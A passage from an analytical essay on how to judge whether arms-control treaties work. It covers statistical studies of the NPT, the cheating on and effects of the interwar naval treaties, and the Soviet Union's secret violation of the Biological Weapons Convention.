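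Their statistical objections were just as serious. One variable in von Stein's first equation predicted signing almost perfectly, which made her estimates unreliable however much data she had. They also reran her model without its adjustment for hidden causes, and the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from about 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

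Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each member with a non-member that looked almost the same beforehand. They sought matches for 66 signatories, in the years around signing, among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. For each period they estimated the country's probability of signing, which averaged 43 per cent for the signatories and 2 per cent for the others, so most of the non-signatories were unsuitable for comparison. They matched between 42 and 47 of the signatories, which were about 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments in the year after signing.

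| How the estimate was made | Estimated reduction in restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of all signatories and non-signatories | 50 points |
| Simmons, controlling for measured differences | up to 27 points |
| Von Stein, also adjusting for hidden differences | about 13 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching similar countries | about 24 points (95% interval: 4 to 43) |

The rows cover different countries and points in time, so they do not measure exactly the same thing, but the simple comparison still clearly gives far too high an estimate. Matching seems the better of the two corrections because readers can check whether the pairs really are alike, but it assumes that no hidden difference remains. Its interval is also wide enough to include both a slight effect and a huge one. These estimates draw on three decades of data about conduct that governments carried out fairly openly,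 so estimates for secret weapons programmes are likely to be worse.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the arms agreement best suited to this approach because it has many members that joined at different times, but the results have still varied. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 quantitative studies found membership associated with less proliferation, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

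CSIS describes three kinds of treaty member that look identical in the data. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. The second wanted them but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too difficult. The third joined in good faith, but a later government regretted it and could not leave without revealing its intentions. The treaty constrains only the second and third, but all three have a reason to claim that they never wanted nuclear weapons.

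Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS, they first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired country-years that were very similar on this and other measures, except that one country had joined and the other had not. From these pairs, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

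Members pursued the bomb at a low rate, but some did so while bound by the treaty. The estimated effect already accounts for them. We would expect this pattern from a partly violated but effective agreement, and it is the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty can be both.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is not conclusive. They acknowledged that they could not measure everything that makes a state want nuclear weapons, and states hide this information. Their checks suggested that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite powerful to reverse the result. So few countries have had nuclear programmes that new evidence about when one began or ended can change the findings. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no analysis of the available data could isolate the treaty's effect.

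Comparing members with non-members can also understate what a treaty achieved, because a treaty can change the behaviour of states that never join. Scharre and Lamberth note that the United States stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions but changed its policies on both. In 2014, for example, it pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

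The method is of little use for agreements between two or three powers. The ABM Treaty had two parties, and no other country resembled either closely enough to serve as a comparison. The Washington treaty included all the leading navies, so it also left no comparable country outside the agreement.

### Watching what happens afterwards

Analysts can also compare what the parties built before and after an agreement ended. They record what the parties had while the limits applied, then track whether and how quickly those parties build the forbidden weapons, and whether states the agreement never covered also speed up. If only the former parties suddenly build more, that suggests the limits had been holding them back. Analysts could apply this method to the missile deployments that followed the end of the INF Treaty in 2019.

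Agreements rarely end at random moments, however. Lamberth and Scharre say they usually collapse because technology or politics has changed, and cite the ABM and INF treaties as examples. The same changes can make states want more weapons. If two governments become more hostile, leave a treaty and start building weapons, the hostility may explain both decisions. A state may also have changed greatly between signing a treaty and leaving it, so what the United States built after it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 is weak evidence of what it would have built without the treaty in 1972.

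If states don't build the restricted weapons after a treaty ends, they may never have wanted them. The treaty may also have had a lasting effect, because engineers moved to other work and factories closed while it was in force. The timing of any later deployment sometimes helps to tell these explanations apart. A state that deploys a new weapon within months of the treaty's end must have designed it earlier, which suggests that the treaty delayed deployment without stopping development.

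### Adding up many agreements

A large collection of cases might seem more reliable than a single case. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, synthesizes quantitative studies of treaties. Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, describes a ten-year project that searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies. One of the team told Nautilus, in *Do international treaties work?*, that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Of the design features negotiators can choose, Hoffman and colleagues thought only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make the other treaties more effective.

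This seriously challenges the assumption that treaties work, but it provides little evidence about the arms agreements in dispute. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work*, the project's own summary, explains that the project covered only treaties involving more than two countries, which excludes the ABM and INF treaties and every other bilateral agreement between Washington and Moscow. According to the summary, treaties in security and several other fields have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to show positive effects, two possibilities that lead to very different conclusions about arms control.

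The common measure used in the synthesis may also understate the effects of treaties on rare events. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, Global Strategy Lab converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero rather than how big it is. A study that finds a treaty reduced something by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5, has a Z-statistic of 2, while one that finds a 40 per cent reduction, with a standard error of 40, has a Z-statistic of only 1. Nuclear programmes and arms races are rare, so studies of them will tend to have large standard errors and low Z-statistics even when a treaty has had a large effect.

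Scharre and Lamberth listed historical attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and gave each a short verdict. They counted an attempt as successful when it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if compliance was imperfect. They thought even partly successful agreements could be valuable. Their list is more useful than one containing only famous treaties because it also includes failures, such as the medieval Church's ban on the crossbow and a submarine ban that states never ratified.

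Their table has no column, however, for what states would have done otherwise, and several verdicts are hard to interpret without one:

- **Naval limits.** They describe the treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 together as "short lived". This says how long the limits lasted, but not how many ships they prevented while they did.
- **Weapons on the Moon.** They call the 1967 ban successful, but they also think that bans on new domains have worked only where the military value was low. There may have been nothing to restrain.
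- **Poison gas.** They credit the 1925 Geneva Protocol with largely restraining battlefield use in the Second World War. Elsewhere they say that fear of retaliation, rather than law, holds armies back, so the armies might have held back without the protocol.
- **Biological and nuclear weapons.** Both main treaties receive the verdict "generally successful, with some exceptions". The same words cover a large secret Soviet programme and a handful of nuclear-armed states, some of which never signed.

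Coding of this kind can reveal patterns worth investigating. Scharre and Lamberth find, for example, that complete bans have usually held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. It can also refute the claim that states never show restraint. But it cannot show that complete bans cause restraint, because states may be more willing to ban a weapon completely when they don't value it much.

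Selection effects also begin before any state signs a treaty. Secure World Foundation's *Evolution of Treaties* (2025), a study of how arms control treaties get made, considers timing and technology among the conditions that favour them. If states conclude treaties mainly when conditions are favourable, those conditions might have slowed the arms race even without a treaty.

### Reporting a range

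None of these methods justifies a single confident figure for the no-agreement baseline. Relying on one figure is riskiest when the imagined world is very different from anything on record. PoliSciData's *When History Misleads*, a summary of work by Gary King and Langche Zeng, warns that conclusions about such cases can depend on the chosen model rather than on the evidence. An analyst who reports only one baseline hides the choice of model from the reader.

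Giving low, middle and high baselines, and stating what would have to be true for each, is better than giving a single estimate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example. Scharre and Lamberth call it a tremendous success by the standards of the time, because many people had expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades and there were nine when they wrote. But they also attribute its success to the difficulty of building nuclear weapons, which would have stopped some states without any treaty. A middle baseline comes from the five countries they name whose nuclear ambitions the treaty is credited with reversing or containing: Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa.

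| Assumption about a world without the treaty | Nuclear-armed states | Difference from the actual nine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, difficulty and alliances would have kept all others out | 9 | 0 |
| All five named countries would have kept or acquired the bomb, and nobody else | 14 | 5 |
| The forecasts of the time were right | 25 to 30 | 16 to 21 |

The low baseline is right only if all five failed or gave up for other reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Fuhrmann and Lupu found. The high baseline is right only if the forecasters correctly judged how many states were willing and able to build a bomb. The middle baseline could be too high, because some of the five might have stopped anyway, or too low, because a neighbour might have armed in response to any that succeeded. A reader who knows more about one of these countries can adjust the estimate without starting again.

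The baselines should come from different kinds of evidence where possible, because estimates that all rely on the same admiral's building plan are not independent. Recording which way each method is likely to err also helps, since averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimates share. Raw building plans and comparisons with weapons the agreement did not limit tend to make it look too effective. Comparisons with non-members can make it look less effective than it was if the non-members also changed their behaviour.

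The most useful check is often to compare what the parties built with what they would plausibly have built without the agreement. In the example of the two rivals that broke a joint limit of 100 missiles and ended up with 130, the agreement reduced their arsenals if they would otherwise have built more than 130. An analyst may not know whether the right baseline is 160 or 250, but can still be confident that the agreement reduced the arsenals by somewhere between 30 and 120 missiles. If the plausible baselines run from 110 to 160, the analyst cannot tell whether the agreement helped, and the effectiveness score should also range from negative to positive. The analyst should repeat the exercise for several dates, because the range of plausible baselines normally widens with each year after the agreement.

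## Did the interwar naval treaties limit fleets despite the cheating?

The naval treaties are a good test of both measures of success because battleships are hard to hide and the three largest navies had announced their building plans before they negotiated. Several navies built ships heavier than the rules allowed and lied about the weight. Their gain from this was small compared with the battleships they stopped building, although tight budgets would probably have prevented some of those battleships even without a treaty.

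### What the treaties limited

The Washington treaty of 1922 capped capital ships and also limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. A new battleship could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, or 33,000 if converted from an unfinished capital ship. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but navies could build as many of these as they liked.

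The London treaty of 1930 closed most of that gap for the three largest navies. According to Naval Gazing, it allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Light cruisers, with guns of up to 6.1 inches, had a separate tonnage limit (100,450 tons for Japan). France and Italy refused to sign this part.

The 1936 treaty still limited ship size, with a cap of 8,000 tons for a new cruiser. But a party could return to 10,000-ton cruisers if it thought another power's shipbuilding threatened its security, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Germany, which had never belonged to the Washington system, had accepted the limits on ship size in its 1935 agreement with Britain.

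### How much the navies cheated

Outsiders could not easily check a ship's standard displacement, because it excluded the fuel that ships carried at sea. Estimates of actual weights therefore come from design papers and trials, and they differ for the same ship.

Japan's Myoko class shows how the excess built up. In early 1924 the designers finished plans for a cruiser of 10,000 tons, the treaty limit. The Naval Staff then insisted on adding torpedo tubes and anti-aircraft guns, which the designers expected to weigh about 500 tons. Navypedia, an online reference on warships, lists the finished ships at 10,980 tons. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, estimates about 11,250 tons for the first of them and states that the staff knew it was breaking the limit. Other estimates go as high as 11,633 tons.

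| Ships | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess | Number of ships | Total excess in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko class (Japan) | 10,000 | 10,980 to 11,633 | 10 to 16% | 4 | 3,900 to 6,500 |
| Mogami class (Japan) | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% | 4 | 10,000 |
| Trento class (Italy) | 10,000 | about 10,300 | 3% | 2 | 600 |
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% | 4 | 5,300 to 6,800 |
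| Bismarck class (Germany) | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% | 2 | 12,000 |
| Lexington and Saratoga (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | 2 | 6,000 |

The Mogami class was the worst case by percentage. By declaring 8,500 tons for each ship, Japan hid about 10,000 tons in all, a tenth of its light cruiser allowance. When British naval intelligence passed on the declared weight in 1935, the Royal Navy's head of ship design replied, "They must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying." The ships were also designed so that their 6.1-inch guns could be replaced with 8-inch ones, which Japan did from 1939, when the limits no longer applied. But the cheating also led to defects in the ships. The first ones were unstable, their welds cracked during gunnery trials, and the repairs slowed them by two knots.

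Italy's naval command let the designers of the Zara class cruisers exceed the treaty limit of 10,000 tons because they could not otherwise combine the armour, guns and speed the navy wanted. Britain found out by luck, when a fuel explosion forced one of the ships, Gorizia, into Gibraltar and British shipyard inspectors saw that she was far over the limit.

Germany began building Bismarck in 1936, while its naval agreement with Britain was in force, and finished her in 1940, after Hitler had renounced it. At the Nuremberg trials, prosecutors charged that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed size. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the evidence did not support this charge. That is hard to reconcile with Bismarck, which was about 6,000 tons over the limit, and it is another reason to doubt the agency's view that the naval powers honoured their treaties.

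Whether the United States cheated depends on how one reads the treaty, which let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships to protect them against air and submarine attack. American designers could not turn the unfinished battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into good carriers within 33,000 tons, so the United States claimed the extra 3,000 tons for them too, an argument no other government made. According to Naval Gazing, the navy listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for almost their entire careers.

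The table leaves out some breaches. Italy's Littorio-class battleships, begun in 1934, weighed more than 40,000 tons. France openly exceeded the 70,000 tons of new battleships that the Washington treaty allowed it while the treaty lasted. By 1935 France was building two of 26,500 tons and one of 35,000, and it started another of 35,000 less than three weeks before the treaty expired. That put it 53,000 tons over, more than all the hidden weight in the table. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had itself undermined the Treaty of Versailles by signing a naval agreement with Germany. Japan's Yamato was not a breach, because Japan began building it after the limits lapsed.

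Together, the ships in the table were between 38,000 and 42,000 tons overweight. A harsher count would be about 125,000 tons, if we add the French excess and about 10,000 tons for the first two Littorios, and assume that Japan hid 3,000 tons in each of its twelve largest cruisers. That is the most that Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, reports for any of those cruisers.

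Some of these lies worked for a long time. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, still listed another class of large Japanese cruisers at 9,850 tons almost a year after Pearl Harbor. But a navy could hide only a limited excess, which the blog Naval Gazing puts at roughly 30 per cent, before the ship's size gave it away. The rules therefore restrained even the navies that cheated. In the blog's example, an enemy cruiser of 12,000 tons that is supposed to weigh 10,000 is still much better to face than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns.

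### The battleships nobody finished

In 1921 the three largest navies were in an arms race. The United States was building the huge programme of warships Congress had approved in 1916. Japan's parliament had funded an "eight-eight" fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain had ordered four battlecruisers and was planning four battleships, all larger than any warship afloat. Nakatani (2021) explains in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* that the United States and Japan had continued their wartime programmes, forcing Britain to try to match them.

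According to Arms Control Wonk, the American proposal that opened the Washington conference would have stopped 15 American, 4 British and 7 Japanese capital ships under construction, as well as 8 that Japan had planned but not begun. In the final agreement, Japan kept the battleship Mutsu, which had just entered service, and the United States finished two battleships that were more than 90 per cent complete. The three navies had therefore begun or ordered 23 ships that they never finished as capital ships (13 American, 6 Japanese and 4 British). Four of these became aircraft carriers.

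Most of the 23 capital ships would have weighed more than 40,000 tons. At 40,000 tons each, they total 920,000 tons. In return for giving up its four battlecruisers, Britain could build two smaller battleships, Nelson and Rodney, which totaled at most 70,000 tons. The net reduction in new capital ships was therefore about 850,000 tons.

This is less than half of the 1,777,000 tons that Michael Krepon reported the three navies gave up. The larger total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it includes many old ships. Britain in particular had many ageing battleships that it could no longer afford to man and would have scrapped anyway. It had put the Dreadnought into reserve before the war ended.

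The overweight ships in the table amount to about 5 per cent of the 850,000 tons, or 15 per cent on the harsher count. The proportions are similar for Japan alone. It gave up six ships it was already building, about 240,000 tons, and gained between 14,000 and 36,000 tons by understating the weight of its cruisers. A ton of cruiser is not worth exactly the same as a ton of battleship, but no reasonable conversion between them would make Japan's gain equal its loss.

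### Would the money have run out anyway?

The 850,000 tons are a fair estimate of the treaty's effect only if the navies would have finished all 23 ships without it, which is doubtful. In August 1919 the British Cabinet decided to stop warship construction and seek a naval agreement with the United States. It also told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no major war for ten years, a policy known as the Ten Year Rule.

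The American Congress was no keener to spend on the navy. According to Hoffman, it rejected President Wilson's proposal for a second large programme in 1919, slowed the first, and cut spending on sailors so far that the navy could not man the ships it had. The next year it cut the naval budget again and voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference.

Japan's naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, when the navy took nearly a third of government spending. After the invitation to Washington arrived, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed the eight-eight fleet, said that there was "no chance" of building it and that he wanted to scrap it. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, concludes from such evidence that the treaty merely ratified what the three governments had already decided.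 Henry Stimson's later remark that Congress and the President had held back American construction in the 1930s fits this view.

But a government that wants to stop an arms race may still be unwilling to stop first. Katō said he would scrap the fleet "when given a chance", and the conference gave him one. He asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo whether he could accept a fleet only 60 per cent as large as America's. They reluctantly agreed, answering that if the talks failed, a much fiercer race would follow, which Japan could not win. British leaders feared that continuing the race would leave the Royal Navy in third place. President Harding planned to tell the other powers that there would be a race if they refused to agree.

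Britain's behaviour is the best evidence that tight budgets alone would not have ended the competition. In 1919 it halted construction and officially expected ten years of peace. Two years later, although money was still short, the government felt it had to respond to continued American and Japanese building, and it ordered four of the largest warships ever designed.

Tight budgets would therefore probably have led the governments to cancel some of the 23 ships and delay others. Congress might well have abandoned the least advanced American ones, and Japan would probably never have begun the last eight ships of its programme, which are not among the 23. It is much less likely that all three governments would have cancelled everything at about the same time without an agreement.

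By the 1930s, the limits were restraining some navies much more than others. According to Hoffman, Japan had 79,000 tons of aircraft carriers in 1936, almost its full allowance, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own, so the cap was not directly restraining it. From 1923 to 1932, Congress authorised only 1 carrier, 22 other surface warships and 6 submarines. In their 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the historians Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi concluded that America's failure to build was the only real change in the Pacific balance before the mid-1930s, and that the gap might have been much wider if Japan had been free to build more.

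The treaties may still have reduced American and British building indirectly. Costlow argues that Congress was reluctant to pay for new ships that the next conference might limit or scrap, and that the British Admiralty found it awkward to ask for more carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. If so, the treaties affected even navies well below their limits. The size of this effect is difficult to judge because the same politicians also had other reasons to save money.

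### The move to cruisers

The negotiators at Washington had tried to limit cruisers too, but Britain wanted about 70 to protect its empire, far more than the others would accept. They settled for a maximum size, which they set high enough for Britain to keep its new Hawkins class. Navies soon treated this maximum as the standard, and they all built 10,000-ton "treaty cruisers" with 8-inch guns.

Japan took this furthest. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. Hoffman reports that by 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. The American navy wanted more cruisers, partly to make up for the Pacific bases the treaty stopped it from developing. But when it asked for large cruisers in the mid-1920s, Congress authorised eight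 and at first paid for only two.

The two navies had 369,000 tons of modern cruisers in 1927, and the 19 capital ships they had abandoned would have weighed about 760,000 tons. So even if they had built all those cruisers in place of battleships, the substitution would have cancelled less than half of the treaty's reduction in tonnage. The true share must be a good deal smaller, because the navies had ordered some of the cruisers before the treaty and would have needed others anyway.

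The 1930 limits on cruisers affected Japan and the United States very differently. Japan's new allowance of 208,850 tons was slightly less than it already had in service or under construction in 1927, while the American allowance was more than twice the American figure for that year. In 1930 and 1931, Japanese naval construction fell to its lowest level since the First World War. Hoffman attributes this to a government that wanted both to respect the treaty and to save money, so the cap was not the only cause. Japan also designed the Mogami class of cruisers under this cap and declared a false weight for it.

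The treaties also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers. Most had used up their battleship tonnage but had plenty of carrier tonnage left, and converting a half-built battlecruiser was an obvious way to use it. American admirals didn't plan this. For years, their main planning board ranked building new carriers below modernising old battleships, and in 1934 the navy was still asking for seven battleships and one carrier. The navy learned how to use large carriers with Lexington and Saratoga, which would have been battlecruisers without the treaty. This was substitution too, but it left the United States with a more useful fleet.

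### Resentment in Japan's navy

Any estimate in tons omits the treaties' effect on Japanese politics. Many Japanese officers believed that they needed 70 per cent of America's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and saw the 60 per cent ratio as dangerous and insulting. On the day Japan accepted it, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji (no relation to the navy minister) was seen in tears, shouting that war with America "starts now".

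According to Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the navy minister who had protected the treaty died in 1923. Katō Kanji then built up the group of officers historians call the Fleet Faction. In 1930 he fought the London treaty, which gave Japan almost 70 per cent in smaller warships overall but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the Emperor's support to get it approved. A gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks after he won the final vote, and he eventually died of his wounds. The Fleet Faction drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior posts, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

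The treaties cut the number of ships in the 1920s, but their most serious drawback was that they gave Japan's most aggressive officers a grievance to organise around, and those officers then helped to destroy the limits. It is much less clear that the officers would have been weaker without a treaty. They already regarded the United States as the likely enemy and wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of the American one. An open race with a country that had several times Japan's industrial capacity might have angered them just as much.

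Some Japanese leaders thought the ratio was a good bargain for this reason. Katō Tomosaburō told colleagues that it would restrain two much stronger powers. According to Naval Gazing, Japan's economy was 18 per cent the size of America's, yet the treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of America's battleship tonnage.

### What happened when the limits ended

The Washington and London limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day. Later in 1937, Japan started *Yamato* and the United States began its first new battleship in well over a decade. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes a similar change in carriers. Japan, no longer bound by a quota, began two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938, and the United States responded by authorising another carrier and speeding up the design of a larger class.

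The timing suggests that the treaties were still delaying new battleships when they ended. Japan, for example, had been designing Yamato since 1934. But the surge is weak evidence of what would have happened without a treaty in 1922, because by 1937 Japan had invaded Manchuria and Germany was rearming. Dingman adds that governments in the 1920s thought cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s many had found that building warships created jobs.

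Some of the increase also came before the treaties expired. In 1933 President Roosevelt set aside nearly a quarter of a billion dollars for warships, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years, to bring the fleet up to the size the treaties allowed. The United States began building up to its treaty limits when its politics changed, and waited until the treaties lapsed to exceed the limits on battleships.

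### A range for the effect

The largest uncertainty is how many of the 23 unfinished capital ships the three navies would have completed, so the table below gives three possibilities. The second column subtracts the 70,000 tons that the treaty allowed for Nelson and Rodney. The third also subtracts 42,000 tons for the overweight ships. The last column is the effectiveness score, with full compliance as the optimum.

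| Share of the 23 ships finished without a treaty | Tons avoided with full compliance | Tons avoided after cheating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 160,000 | 118,000 | 0.74 |
| Half | 390,000 | 348,000 | 0.89 |
| All | 850,000 | 808,000 | 0.95 |

With the stricter count of 125,000 tons of breaches, the scores fall to 0.22, 0.68 and 0.85. Both counts overstate the harm from cheating while the treaties were in force, because Germany and Italy did not finish their oversized battleships until 1940 or later.

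None of these figures accounts for substitution. In the first row, twelve extra 10,000-ton cruisers would cancel the reduction, and the treaty could easily have led the three navies to build that many. In the second row, it would take about 35, and it is hard to believe the treaty led to that many. The possible effect on total tonnage therefore ranges from roughly zero to about 800,000 tons.

The middle of that range seems most likely. Budgets were pushing all three governments towards cuts, but Britain's return to building in 1921 shows that they still reacted to one another. If the navies would have finished half the ships without the treaty, and the treaty led them to build ten extra cruisers, it reduced their fleets by about 250,000 tons, equivalent to six large battleships. This estimate is for the 1920s, since building plans from 1921 are a poor guide to the 1930s.

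### The historians' verdicts and the war of 1941

The generation that fought in the Pacific judged the treaties by the war. Rear Admiral Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the American navy in the Second World War, thought the treaties had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and that the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed one. According to Dingman, Japanese historians after the war thought, by contrast, that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided the war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals and generals.

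Morison's argument about ships is weak because he assumes that Congress would have paid for a larger fleet, when it would not even pay for the one the treaties allowed. He has a better case on Guam and the Philippines, where the treaty did forbid new fortifications. Even without that ban, though, Congress might not have paid to fortify them. The treaty let the United States fortify Hawaii, and Hoffman notes that the country spent almost nothing on doing so.

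Later historians, who had access to the archives, were less sweeping. Dingman finds general agreement that the treaties improved relations and saved money, that they did not end the rivalry between naval officers, and that they depended on international conditions, which were favourable in the 1920s and hostile in the 1930s. During the Cold War, scholars used the same history to argue about whether states can limit arms without also settling the political disputes behind them. Emily Goldman summarised that debate in *Sunken Treaties*. The 1922 bargain supports the view that they can't, since it came with separate agreements on China and the Pacific islands.

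The historian John Kuehn studied how the limits affected naval thinking. According to Dingman's summary, Kuehn argues that the lack of bases and the shortage of money forced American officers to rethink their ships and how to fight across an ocean. The Royal Navy became more conservative and relied too heavily on battleships and its base at Singapore. Japan's navy concentrated on ratios and one decisive battle, and neglected intelligence and the defence of its merchant ships. If Kuehn is right, the treaties may have helped the United States in ways that can't be measured by counting ships.

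Costlow makes the most direct attempt to connect the treaties with the war, arguing that they contributed to the failure to deter Japan. In September 1941 a Japanese government document warned that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. Costlow believes the Washington limits first created this opportunity to attack, and slow British and American rearmament prolonged it.

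This argument is in some tension with Costlow's claim that the treaty only ratified decisions already made. If governments would have cut their fleets anyway, the treaty cannot have weakened them much. Both claims can be true only if the treaty did little in 1922 but later encouraged politicians to wait for more agreements instead of rearming. That is possible, but the limits had ended almost five years before Pearl Harbor, and the Japanese document was about the fleet that America was then building.

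The tonnage that the treaties prevented and the tonnage that navies hid don't show whether the treaties made the war more likely. Hoffman found no sign that Japan's extra cruiser weight affected any battle, and credited Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. Without the treaties, the United States might have had a stronger fleet in 1941 and deterred Japan's attack. But Japan might also have had several more battleships by the late 1920s, while the American Congress still did not want to pay for a navy.

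## Did the Biological Weapons Convention restrain anyone while the Soviet Union broke it?

The Soviet Union hid an entire biological arsenal, a far larger violation than the few thousand tons per ship that navies hid when they cheated on the interwar treaties. It was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, in 1975, and for the next seventeen years it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Measured against full compliance, the convention failed disastrously. What would have happened without it is harder to judge, because governments did not announce plans for germ weapons as they had for battleships.

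### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It does not list specific banned germs. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so the same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on its owners' intent.

The British draft of 1969 would have banned weapons research and provided for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add verification, but the United States rejected it. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review of a century of such treaties, notes that no biological weapons treaty yet has mandatory verification and that compliance depends largely on trust.

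Many governments think verification could never work for biological weapons. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) explains that a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory or a dairy from the outside, and is not much easier to tell apart from the inside. Smithson thinks these governments are too pessimistic, because United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme in the 1990s even though Iraq tried hard to hide it. But Iraq had just lost a war, and few governments would accept such intrusive inspections voluntarily.

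### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. Smithson dates the modern programme to a secret decree of 1971, a year before the Soviet Union signed the convention. In 1973 another decree created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did weapons work and also made medicines and veterinary products. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

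At its height the programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff, according to Smithson. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 of them, a defence ministry directorate employed 15,000, and the agriculture ministry employed 10,000 for work against crops and livestock. The rest worked for other bodies, such as the health ministry and the Academy of Sciences.

These totals are uncertain because they depend heavily on what defectors and former staff remembered. They also include many people who did not know what their work was for. At one large institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. But even if the estimate were double the true figure, the Soviet programme would have been almost ten times as large as the American one, which employed about 3,400 people during the Cold War.

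Outsiders got their first strong clue of the Soviet violation in 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological institute. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet government accused them of harming the convention and détente. The American suspicion was correct, but the United States couldn't prove it because it had no right to inspect the institute.

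Proof of the Soviet violation came from defectors. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to the West. On 15 May 1990 the American and British governments made a formal diplomatic protest based on what he had told them. Soviet weapons officials drafted a denial, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took it to the foreign ministry. The deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, replied that he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Alibekov defected in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek.

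By then the Soviet leadership had been discussing the programme for years. In November 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was working on a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machinery for filling weapons. Negotiations on a different treaty, the ban on chemical weapons, prompted this because that treaty was likely to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. The weapons officials won repeated extensions, and the destruction took place between about 1989 and 1991. Advanced research continued. Smithson reports that in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new agents and production plants.

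Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it that April. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a joint statement in which Russia acknowledged that the violation had lasted until March of that year. The statement also promised visits to one another's sites, known as the Trilateral process. Visitors did see Biopreparat's institutes, but Russian negotiators insisted on agreeing definitions and rules before anyone entered the military institutes, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The process had ended by 1996, and Western inspectors never got into the three main military institutes.

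Russia has never published a full account of the Soviet programme. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the American National Defense University, knew of no public report that any country still had a large programme. But it said the United States could not confirm that past illegal programmes had ended, because talks and voluntary declarations had not settled the matter.

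### Iraq and South Africa

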